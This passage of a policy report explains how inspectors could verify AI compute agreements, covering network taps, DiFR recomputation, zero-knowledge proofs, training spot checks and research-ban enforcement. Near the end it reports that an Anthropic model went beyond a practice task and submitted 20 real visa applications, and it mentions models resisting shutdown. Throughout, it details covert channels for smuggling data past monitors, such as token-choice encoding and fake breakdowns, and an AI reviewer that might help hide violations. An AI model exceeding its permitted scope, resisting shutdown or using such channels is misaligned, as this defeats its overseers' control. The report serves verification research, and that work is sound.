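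The gateway also holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing. It then fingerprints the packets' content.

Each fingerprint needs to cover enough content that A can't guess it. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary may contain only about 200,000 tokens. If each fingerprint covered one token in a standard wrapper, A could try every possible token, as with a bare "passed" or "failed", and read B's answers. Fingerprinting 100 packets together leaves far too many combinations to try.

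B also has to store what it sent. The researchers assume a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes per token. This comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Storing that on ordinary hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and more compact formatting would considerably reduce the storage needed.

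The researchers simulated the device in the programming language Python rather than building it. The simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while the cluster in their storage estimate would send about 8,000 times as much. They argue that the separate parts already exist and that other engineers have rewritten traffic at 100 gigabits a second. This is good evidence that the parts are fast enough, but it doesn't show whether the whole device would survive a determined attack. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

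### Information that could still get out

The gateway is meant to stop B from getting the results of a secret workload out unnoticed, but it doesn't stop B from running one. The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. When two words are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences can decide which one the model writes, so a check that reruns the model has to tolerate some mismatches. B could use this tolerance to choose words that encode a hidden message.

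*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an estimate of 0.1 bits per token for this channel. With 200,000 GPUs writing 2,000 tokens a second each, it adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, B could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy answering requests and B controls all the answers. Rerunning the work with exactly the same rounding would remove most of B's opportunity to smuggle out data.

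B could also fake breakdowns and use the moment an answer breaks off as a signal. A cluster of this size might plausibly report about 96 hardware failures a day, each of which could carry 13 bits. B could then send only about 1,000 bits a day, far too little to transmit a model.

It may still be enough to send out an idea. A two-page description of a better training algorithm contains roughly 40,000 bits, which B could send out in about 40 days through fake breakdowns, or in about a thousandth of a second through the model's answers. This is a serious weakness if the rule is meant to slow automated AI research, because the most valuable product of that research may be very short. The researchers recognise the general problem and want other tools to check that the chips had no time for secret work.

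The gateway also does not restrict what customers send, so B could hide instructions for a secret workload in ordinary requests.

There must also be no way for data to leave the building without passing the taps. In the laboratory, researchers have made a computer's memory act as a radio transmitter that sends about 1,000 bits a second over three metres. Power lines can carry signals too. Cankaya proposes enclosures, filters and jamming, and he thinks keeping such leaks below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That limit would stop B from moving a model or a large volume of answers, but at 1,000 bits a second B could still send the two-page description in 40 seconds.

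### Traffic between chips

To catch the secret workload itself, A can look inside the data centre. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and they load models and data from storage. In his note on taps, Cankaya compares the places where A could record traffic:

| Links | What the taps record | Materials, as a share of the data centre's cost | When they could be in place |
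|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to the outside world | Requests, answers and engineers' commands | Under 0.01% | First |
| Chips to storage | Models and data that the chips load, and copies saved during training | Under 1% | After months, or perhaps a year |
| Chips to other chips | Random samples of intermediate results | About 0.2% to 1.5% | After several years, or sooner in an emergency |

Traffic between chips is hard to record because there is too much of it to store in full. The unit of 256 GPUs that sends less than one gigabit a second to the outside world has links to other units that can carry more than 200,000 gigabits a second.

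Cankaya would put a splitter on every one of these fibres and connect the splitters to an optical switch that randomly selects one fibre at a time. The taps might record only 0.01% of the traffic, but B couldn't know which 0.01%. Each sample would be a large block of numbers that practically identifies the computation it came from. B would label the samples, and computers in the checking room would rerun the declared work to see whether it produced the same numbers.

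This equipment would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million, which is well within Cankaya's cost ceiling. Its effect on the network is a bigger worry. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the signal on the working link, and some links have little light to spare. Cankaya concludes from measurements by Meta that the loss would noticeably increase failures across a large network, and even a brief failure can interrupt a training run. A 5% splitter takes less light from the link but gives the tap a fainter signal.

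Supply is also a problem. If the world had AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s, which could happen by 2027, Cankaya's method would need about 390,000 optical switches. The industry made about 10,000 in 2023, so he would begin with the outside links and add the others as production grows.

### Work that never crosses a tapped cable

Splitters work only on optical fibre, but chips in the same rack often communicate through copper. Nvidia already connects 72 chips this way and plans racks with 576. Cankaya thinks one of the larger racks could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. None of the traffic between its chips would cross a fibre that A could split.

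Google's AI chips pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because more than 9,000 of them can work together in a single pod. The fibres inside a pod carry light in both directions at the same wavelength and have very little signal to spare, so splitters are hard to add. If A could tap only the links between pods, B could complete a frontier training run without sending data over any of them.

To tap copper, engineers have to read the electrical signal and resend it, or the manufacturer has to build a copying function into its network switches. Cankaya expects either method to be expensive and to take at least a year before production can start. Both need the suppliers' help and would make A rely on a supplier's chip to copy the traffic faithfully, which the splitters were supposed to avoid.

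Encryption can make traffic unreadable even where A can tap it. B usually holds the keys and can bring them to the checking room later. But the protected environments described in the previous section can hide the keys even from the data centre's owner, in order to protect customers. If the chips then discard the keys, nobody can read the recorded traffic, including an inspector who relies on taps.

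B would still have to get its instructions, data and results past the taps on the outside links, and any new model past the taps on the storage links. The storage taps would not reveal extra use of a model that B had already declared, and secret research by AI agents would probably involve such extra use.

### Emptying the memory and measuring the power

A secret workload must store its model and data somewhere. In a memory wipe, A fills all of a server's memory with random numbers and then asks for some of them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so if B kept a hidden model in a tenth of the memory, it would have to discard a tenth of the numbers. If A then asked for thirty numbers chosen at random, at least one would be missing about 96% of the time.

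B might fetch the missing numbers from another server, but that takes one or two microseconds, compared with roughly 0.1 microseconds to read them from local memory. A could measure this difference in principle, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. It is simpler to disconnect the servers from one another during the test.

Wiping the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in drives would take hours. The chips can't serve customers during a wipe, so A could do this only occasionally. B could also start another secret workload afterwards, though it would have to bring any undeclared model in past the taps. Amodo has published initial experiments with memory wipes, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work.

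Power measurement is cruder but can run all the time. Chips draw more electricity when they are working, and A can put its own meter on the supply. If the workloads in B's record should have used 6 megawatts and the meter shows 9, B would have to explain the difference. The meter can't show what the extra work was, and B could try to hide it by overstating the power that its declared work needs. Power plays only a small part in Cankaya's design. He mentions a demonstration in which a Claude model used readings of power, memory use and temperature to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of the model.

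He puts more weight on resource accounting, the kind of check Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020, in which declared work must account for all the available computing power. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so B could explain a gap as idle time. A power meter would help test that claim, because idle chips use less electricity.

The accounting works only if the recorded workloads are genuine. If B invented workloads to fill the gap, its record would look complete while its chips did something else. The computers in the checking room therefore have to rerun the declared workloads and compare the results with those recorded.

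## Checking the record by recomputation and proof

Even if B has been honest, the computers in the checking room may produce a different lentil soup recipe when they rerun the customer's request. Computers round their results, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get different totals.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of any number. To score the word "lentils" as the next word of the recipe, it has to add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4.

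- If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. The same thing happens three more times, so the total is 100.
- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6. Adding 100 makes 101.6, which it rounds to 102.

If "beans" scores 101, the model writes "beans" in the first case and "lentils" in the second. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the recipe may differ too.

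Real chips keep more digits, but they do an enormous number of additions for each token. The order of those additions depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software and got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its highest-scoring token.

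Inspectors who insisted on an exact match would constantly accuse B of cheating over rounding differences, but if they accepted anything similar, B could use a different model. They can either measure the mismatch and decide whether rounding explains it, or make the computers round identically.

### Measuring the mismatch

Karvonen and colleagues measure it with DiFR ("divergence from reference"). They meant the method for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly running a cheaper version of the model they pay for, but it also suits B's case.

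It relies on how models choose words. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total, so that answers vary. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, known as the seed. An inspector who knows the seed can therefore recreate the noise:

1. B and the inspector fix a seed for each request, and B's servers answer as usual.
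2. The inspector gives the prompt and B's whole answer to a trusted copy of the declared model.
3. At each position in the answer, the copy scores the possible next tokens, given what B's model had written up to that point. The inspector adds the same noise.
4. The inspector subtracts the total for B's token from the highest total. The gap is zero if B's token has the highest total.
5. The inspector caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with that of honest runs.

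For one token, the gap is

highest value of (score + *T* × noise) − (score + *T* × noise) for B's token

where *T* is the temperature, a setting for how random the answers are. Suppose the totals are 5.4 for "lentils", 5.3 for "beans" and 3.3 for "rice". If B's recipe has "beans", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "rice", the gap is 2.1, which rounding very rarely produces.

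Because the copy always continues from B's text, one mismatch does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. The copy can also process the whole answer in parallel, which is often three to five times as fast as writing it.

Fixing the seed leaves B very little freedom. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Without the seed, an inspector could check only whether B's answer was likely. B could defeat this check by running a compressed model and adjusting its temperature until its answers looked about as likely as they should. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler check did little better than chance, but DiFR still worked.

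### What DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts. They collected honest answers from different chips and software, then changed one thing at a time, such as storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This is a form of quantisation, which reduces the resources a model needs to run but makes it less precise.

They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of altered output scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, when the honest answers came from more than one type of chip.

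| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit memory of the conversation | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

DiFR detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. It had trouble detecting the small change in temperature because different chips already produced mismatches of similar size. When the inspector used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

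AUC can make a test look more practical than it is. If inspectors tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches, the corresponding figure for 4-bit weights is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 only at 1,000. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for an agreement between rival states, since checking a million honest batches a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. Inspectors would have to combine evidence from many more tokens before accusing B.

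A second version of DiFR needs far fewer tokens. As a model processes a token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, or activations. B's servers multiply these by an agreed random matrix that reduces them to a handful of numbers, and save the result. The multiplication roughly preserves the distance between two sets of activations, so the inspector can do the same with the trusted copy's activations and measure how far apart the two results are. This version detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens. It needed 25–75% less data than an earlier method, TOPLOC, which saves the largest activations.

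However, activations show only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. B could have a forbidden model write the text and then run it through the approved one to get the right activations. A provider trying to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the expensive model. But a state hiding a research programme might be willing to pay to run both models, so A would also want the seed check.

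Karvonen and colleagues did not test models with more than 30 billion weights. They also left out speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. Their substitutions did not include a fine-tuned model, one that a developer has trained a little further. This gap is important because B could pass the safety tests and then train its model to stop refusing dangerous requests. An entirely different model would probably be easier to detect than a compressed one, but a lightly retrained one could be harder.

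A high score can have causes other than cheating. In November 2025, the researchers checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Two had scores consistent with the versions they advertised, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference.

### Making the numbers identical

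In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) try to remove the mismatch altogether. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a separate sum. Their software library, RepOps, fixes the order in which a chip adds the terms within each sum, but still lets it compute many sums at once. An honest rerun should then match to the last bit, so the inspector only has to compare hashes.

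This slows the chips down because they can do less in parallel. On Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, a model with 1 billion weights took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train, and one with 8 billion took 98% longer to run. RepOps also works on only one GPU at a time and needs 32-bit numbers, although developers commonly use shorter ones.

Getting identical results slows training much less if the rerun uses the same kind of chips and software as the original. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for training a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. But in Cankaya's checking room, each side brings computers that it trusts. If one side trusts only Chinese chips and the other only American ones, they will need something like RepOps or have to go back to measuring the mismatch.

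Verde also offers a way to settle disagreements between two computers. Both save hashes at, say, 20 points in the job. A referee finds the first point where the hashes differ, and both computers redo the stretch before it with 20 finer checkpoints. They repeat this until they have found the single operation on which they disagree, and the referee does that operation itself. Each computer redoes less than 6% of the job:

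1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19 ≈ 5.3%

In the checking room, a referee could stop A from blocking a verdict by deliberately making its own computer disagree. The referee, which could be a fairly modest machine, would identify whose computer was wrong.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof would let B show that it had done a computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. If such proofs took little compute, A would not need the checking room. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for it once they mature.

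These proofs work because a false equation almost always fails at a random point. Suppose B claims that (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) equals *x*² + 4*x* + 2 for every *x*. Instead of multiplying out the brackets, A can pick a random whole number *x* between one and a million and compare the two sides. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of *x*, so a false claim has at most a two-in-a-million chance of passing. Real proofs turn the model's whole computation into equations, commit B to every value in them, and test them at random points. The commitments and some added randomness keep the values secret.

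A can check such a proof in seconds or less, but B needs a great deal of computation to produce it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the current systems, and the table gives some of its figures for the computation required.

| What B proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
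| A whole answer | 270 million | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per token |

These systems ran on different hardware and offer different levels of security, so Xia and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. They also list a company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, using one H100. That would be a considerable advance, but the only source is the company's blog, and no independent reviewer has confirmed it.

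Proofs require a lot of computing resources, partly because AI chips are designed for short, approximate numbers, while some proofs use exact numbers about 256 bits long. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, these results took up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the system had to process the model one layer at a time.

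Most systems also convert the model to whole numbers before the proof is made, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran. The difference matters to an inspector who wants to match the proof to recorded traffic, but hardly to a customer who wants to know which model answered.

Methods that need less computation have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a standard proof for a 7-billion-weight model, which took 388 seconds, with a new method that took a few milliseconds. In the new method, B reveals the values and weights along one path through the network instead of proving the whole computation, so every check would give A a small piece of B's model.

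Proofs may be useful sooner for test results. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score on them. The proof took 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a 13-billion-weight model, though this measurement covers only the main operations. The method would let B prove that its secret model had passed an agreed test. However, B would see the questions, so A could not safely reuse them for B's next model.

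### Checking a training run

A training run may last for months, and every step depends on the ones before it. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. He proposed rerunning only selected segments between checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Earlier researchers had developed this idea for proving who owned a model.

B first has to commit to its training data, code, starting weights and random seed. At each checkpoint it also has to commit to everything that affects the next step, including the current weights and the state of the optimiser, the software that adjusts them. The optimiser keeps running averages of recent adjustments, so *OVIG* (2026) includes its state in each commitment. The inspector also needs to know how far B had got through the data, and which software and number formats it was using.

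B can combine all these commitments into one short number using a Merkle tree. It hashes each checkpoint, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. B can later prove that a particular checkpoint belongs to the tree without showing the others.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a spot check that works like this:

1. B divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and hands over the final hash for a batch of checkpoints.
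2. A random number that did not exist until then determines which segments the inspector will check.
3. B keeps those segments and may delete the rest.
4. The inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the steps with the committed data, and measures how far the result is from B's checkpoint at the end.
5. The inspector divides this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment.

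For example, if the weights moved 50 units and the rerun ended 0.1 units from B's checkpoint, the error is 0.2%, which may well be rounding. If the rerun ended 40 units away, B did not do the training it declared.

Storage is manageable for a frontier developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies need 81 terabytes. The optimiser's state can add twice that amount.

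As with other records, a small sample easily misses small violations. If B used forbidden data in only ten segments, an inspector who reran 1% of all segments would have about a 10% chance of checking at least one of them.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that does not require repeating the training. A model temporarily memorizes the data it has just trained on, so a checkpoint should predict recent examples unusually well. If it doesn't, B probably did not train on the data it declared. In experiments, the paper's methods caught every attack then known against the older proofs of ownership. Arun and colleagues object that both this test and the older proofs lack rigorous security guarantees, and note that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods.

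Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to combine spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. B's chips would fingerprint selected intermediate results at every step, and network taps would fingerprint the traffic between servers. When A challenged a step, B would rerun it and prove that a random sample of the results matched both sets of fingerprints. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Proving training by existing methods would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself, according to an estimate they cite from Baker and colleagues.

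Their figure does not include making the proofs. Most of the figure is the slowdown from identical rounding, which they take from the test on a 7-billion-weight model and apply to a model with 405 billion weights. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many frontier models need at least one of these. The researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 problems to solve first.

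### A faithful run can still break the rules

A successful rerun shows that the declared code and data produced the declared weights, but not that the agreement allowed the training. If B trains on data about making viruses more dangerous and declares it, the rerun will match. Somebody still has to search the data for forbidden material, add up the compute, and compare both with the agreement.

B could also hide forbidden training by doing it elsewhere and declaring the resulting model as its starting weights. Every declared segment would then match, even though most of the compute went undeclared. A can prevent this by requiring B to start from random weights generated from an agreed seed.

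The origins of the training data and code are harder to trace. A forbidden model may have written some of the data, and AI agents may have discovered the training algorithm in breach of a pacing rule. Rerunning the algorithm shows what it does, but not who or what invented it.

### The cost of rerunning 1%

Take the data centre with 200,000 GPUs from the previous section, and suppose that all its work is answering requests. One percent of this work would occupy 2,000 GPUs. Checking an answer is roughly four times as fast as writing it, so 500 GPUs could do the checking. The checking room needs three sets of them:

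200,000 × 1% ÷ 4 × 3 = 1,500 GPUs

This is 0.75% of the data centre, or about $70 million at Colossus 1's cost per GPU. It is just within the 1% that Cankaya considers ideal. If identical rounding doubled the running time, the share would rise to 1.5%. Checking training takes more computing because the inspector has to repeat every step in full. Rerunning 1% of it three times would take 3%.

These figures fit poorly with Cankaya's hope that the checking room could be as small as three racks. If each rack held 72 GPUs, the room could check only about 0.14% of the answers. B could then run about 2,100 illicit workloads, rather than 300, before the chance of catching it reached 95%. A would have to accept weaker detection or guard a larger room.

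Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than rerunning the work. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the work it covers, proving 1% of the data centre's work would take ten times as much computation as its entire workload. To keep the extra computation to 1%, B could prove only one workload in 100,000. For the next few years, rerunning the work looks like the only practical way to check a large sample.

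### Amodo's pilot

Amodo is trying to turn this approach into a working system. In its pilot, network taps record the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and DiFR compares reruns with that record. Amodo is separately developing better taps, ways of fingerprinting network traffic, power analysis and memory wipes. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a red team attacks such tools.

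Amodo has not announced any results from the pilot or named the models it will run. Karvonen and colleagues already tested DiFR on H200s, so another demonstration that it can detect a compressed model would add little. It would be more useful to know whether the system can match tapped traffic to individual requests on a busy rack, and how many false alarms it raises in a month of honest operation.

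Amodo also wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most to them, since some tools can check only one kind of claim. One example it gives is showing that the model a company uses for internal AI research has passed certain tests. A system like the pilot might confirm that the approved model wrote an answer. If that answer contained a better training algorithm and an engineer copied it into a notebook, the rerun would match, but A would still have to find out what B's researchers did with the algorithm.

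## Checking research, staff and company conduct

If A and B have agreed to slow research, a complete and honest record of B's computing can still miss what B has learned.

Better algorithms also weaken a compute cap that everybody obeys. If efficiency triples every year, as in an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, a developer training at the cap would get nine times as much out of the same compute after two years. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would then be worth 9 × 10^24 FLOP at today's efficiency, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, the parties would have to cut it to a ninth of its original level.

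In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft agreement. He cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had taken the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight H100s fit in one server, and MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

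### What makes a research ban checkable

Scher does not say which research governments should ban. He looks at what would make a ban easier or harder to verify:

- **Scale.** Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need bigger experiments, which are easier to find. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds them back.
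- **People.** Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at tens of thousands, though estimates run from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom one counts.
- **Law.** He guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a year's worth would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the guess speculative.
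- **Automation.** Today a secret project needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, it needs only chips, and the threat of prison does nothing to deter copies of a model.

For these reasons, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Automation helps inspectors in one way, since watching AI agents closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people.

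He lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review of papers before publication |
| Check what declared chips do | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of requests and answers, lists of approved models |
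| Stop dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Limits on models that are good at AI research, better protection of weights and algorithms |

Scher thinks governments could easily introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees that their company is doing no banned research. Most of the checks on chips need much more development. A list of approved models, for example, requires some assurance that those models can't do banned research, but nobody can reliably put an upper limit on what a model can do.

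He left out the ideas he found least promising and warns that some of the 28 may also prove undesirable, though he doesn't say which. He says whistleblower programmes intrude very little, while some other mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can't report a false declaration if they have never seen it. Baker and colleagues would therefore let B's staff read, in confidence, some of the claims B makes to A. Staff would also meet A's inspectors regularly and in person. If everybody attends, going to a meeting doesn't mark anybody as an informer. The inspectors would ask only about violations, so that the meetings don't become a way to collect trade secrets.

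Money can encourage people to come forward. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in countries that punish informers, he suggests offering asylum to the whole family.

The value of such a programme depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be

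1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

With 15 people, it would be 14%. The real figure for a secret project would probably be even lower, because its leaders would choose people they trusted.

Automation makes small teams more practical. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also mention requiring companies to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody at B could remove this training, but that person might then tell others about it.

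Whistleblowers can also protect the hardware checks. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it. A state that wanted to sabotage a chip would have to keep all of them quiet.

### Review of code and of agents' work

Scher describes two kinds of code review. In the first, an AI system screens all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a declared company. It might tell inspectors that a certain file contains a new training algorithm without showing them the file.

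In the second, inspectors review the code for every training run on monitored chips, or every run above a certain size. If a secret team finds a better algorithm using eight chips, it still needs a large cluster to turn that algorithm into a frontier model, and most large clusters are under inspection. The inspectors check that every method in the code was known before the ban or has no bearing on frontier AI, so they might spot the new one. They can't stop the team from using it in a large data centre they don't know about.

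B might show the reviewers harmless code and run something else. Recomputation could catch this, but it doesn't cover research code that B fails to declare. The AI reviewer could also make mistakes, since a new algorithm may differ from an old one by only a few lines. It could be fooled by disguised code or, in the worst case, deliberately help hide a violation.

Scher assumes a halt, under which any relevant new method is suspicious. A pacing rule would probably allow new methods from engineers but restrict those from AI agents. Since inspectors couldn't tell from the code whether a method came from an engineer or an agent, they would have to screen what people ask the agents to do and what the agents produce.

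AI companies already use automated classifiers to catch requests for things like weapon designs. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily extend these classifiers to cover AI research, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that the classifiers check every request. A company could also disguise a research task as ordinary programming.

### Interviews and inspections

Interviews can catch people who don't want to confess. If B has invented a cover story, inspectors can question its staff separately and compare their answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but that official might also intimidate a witness from a secret state project.

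Scher would sponsor research into better lie detectors, although scientists have not established that today's polygraphs work for screening staff. He thinks even a weak signal could show inspectors where to look next. But Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be at least as useful for identifying dissidents as for enforcing an AI agreement.

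Inspectors can also look for documents. Research is hard to do without notes and experiment logs, so even a careful team may leave some behind. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. No member has ever used this right, which suggests that governments find it politically damaging to accuse one another this way.

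Inspectors would also need an address to get a warrant. A server with eight H100s could be in any office, so they would usually need a tip from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency first.

### What companies disclose about automated research

Governments could learn a lot about automated research by asking for it. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish information of five kinds:

- what drives AI progress in general
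- how well AI performs particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the values and rules it trains its models to follow

They point out that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training method in detail in 2020, so this would partly restore an old practice. They doubt it would help China much, because leading Chinese companies probably already know most of the general science.

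Companies now choose what to measure, so nobody can compare the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic with OpenAI's research intern. Even if both companies reported shares, the two might not be comparable. Suppose AI leads all of a company's 90 one-hour research tasks but none of its 10 forty-hour tasks. It then leads 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the working hours (90 of 490). The company could report 18% to look cautious or 90% to impress investors.

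A common measure would need an agreed list of tasks, a way to weight them, a definition of "leads" and a rater outside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, wrote in June that there were not yet any metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

Proposals also differ on whether disclosure should be compulsory. Fist and colleagues would leave disclosure of the science voluntary and have Congress require disclosure only on risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the rules that models follow. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Voluntary figures are useful for research, but a company can stop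 publishing them just when they become alarming, so an agreement that relied on them would have to make publication compulsory.

### Two bills in Congress

Neither of the two main US bills on this subject is law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would cover models that the Commerce Department considers capable enough to pose significant risks. Developers would have to report a dangerous incident within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable incidents would include attempts to resist shutdown, theft of a model's weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

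The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally. But Fist and colleagues quote one of its triggers as a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research because people tell it to, so on a plain reading that work would not set off this trigger.

The FRONTIER Act, from July, is broader. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish a plan for managing severe risks, undergo independent audits, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The plan would have to explain how the developer reviews risks before using a new model internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

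In September, the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

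The versions also differ on state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Trahan's summary of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but by the end of the month she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology had warned that Congress might displace state laws before anyone had developed the federal metrics and trained the assessors, and this change reduces that danger.

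Any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump prefers voluntary measures. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

In the meantime, the government relies on guidance. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that they cover "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's controls. They also cover near-misses. One of Anthropic's models, for instance, was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice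 form failed to load, the model found the real website and over time submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

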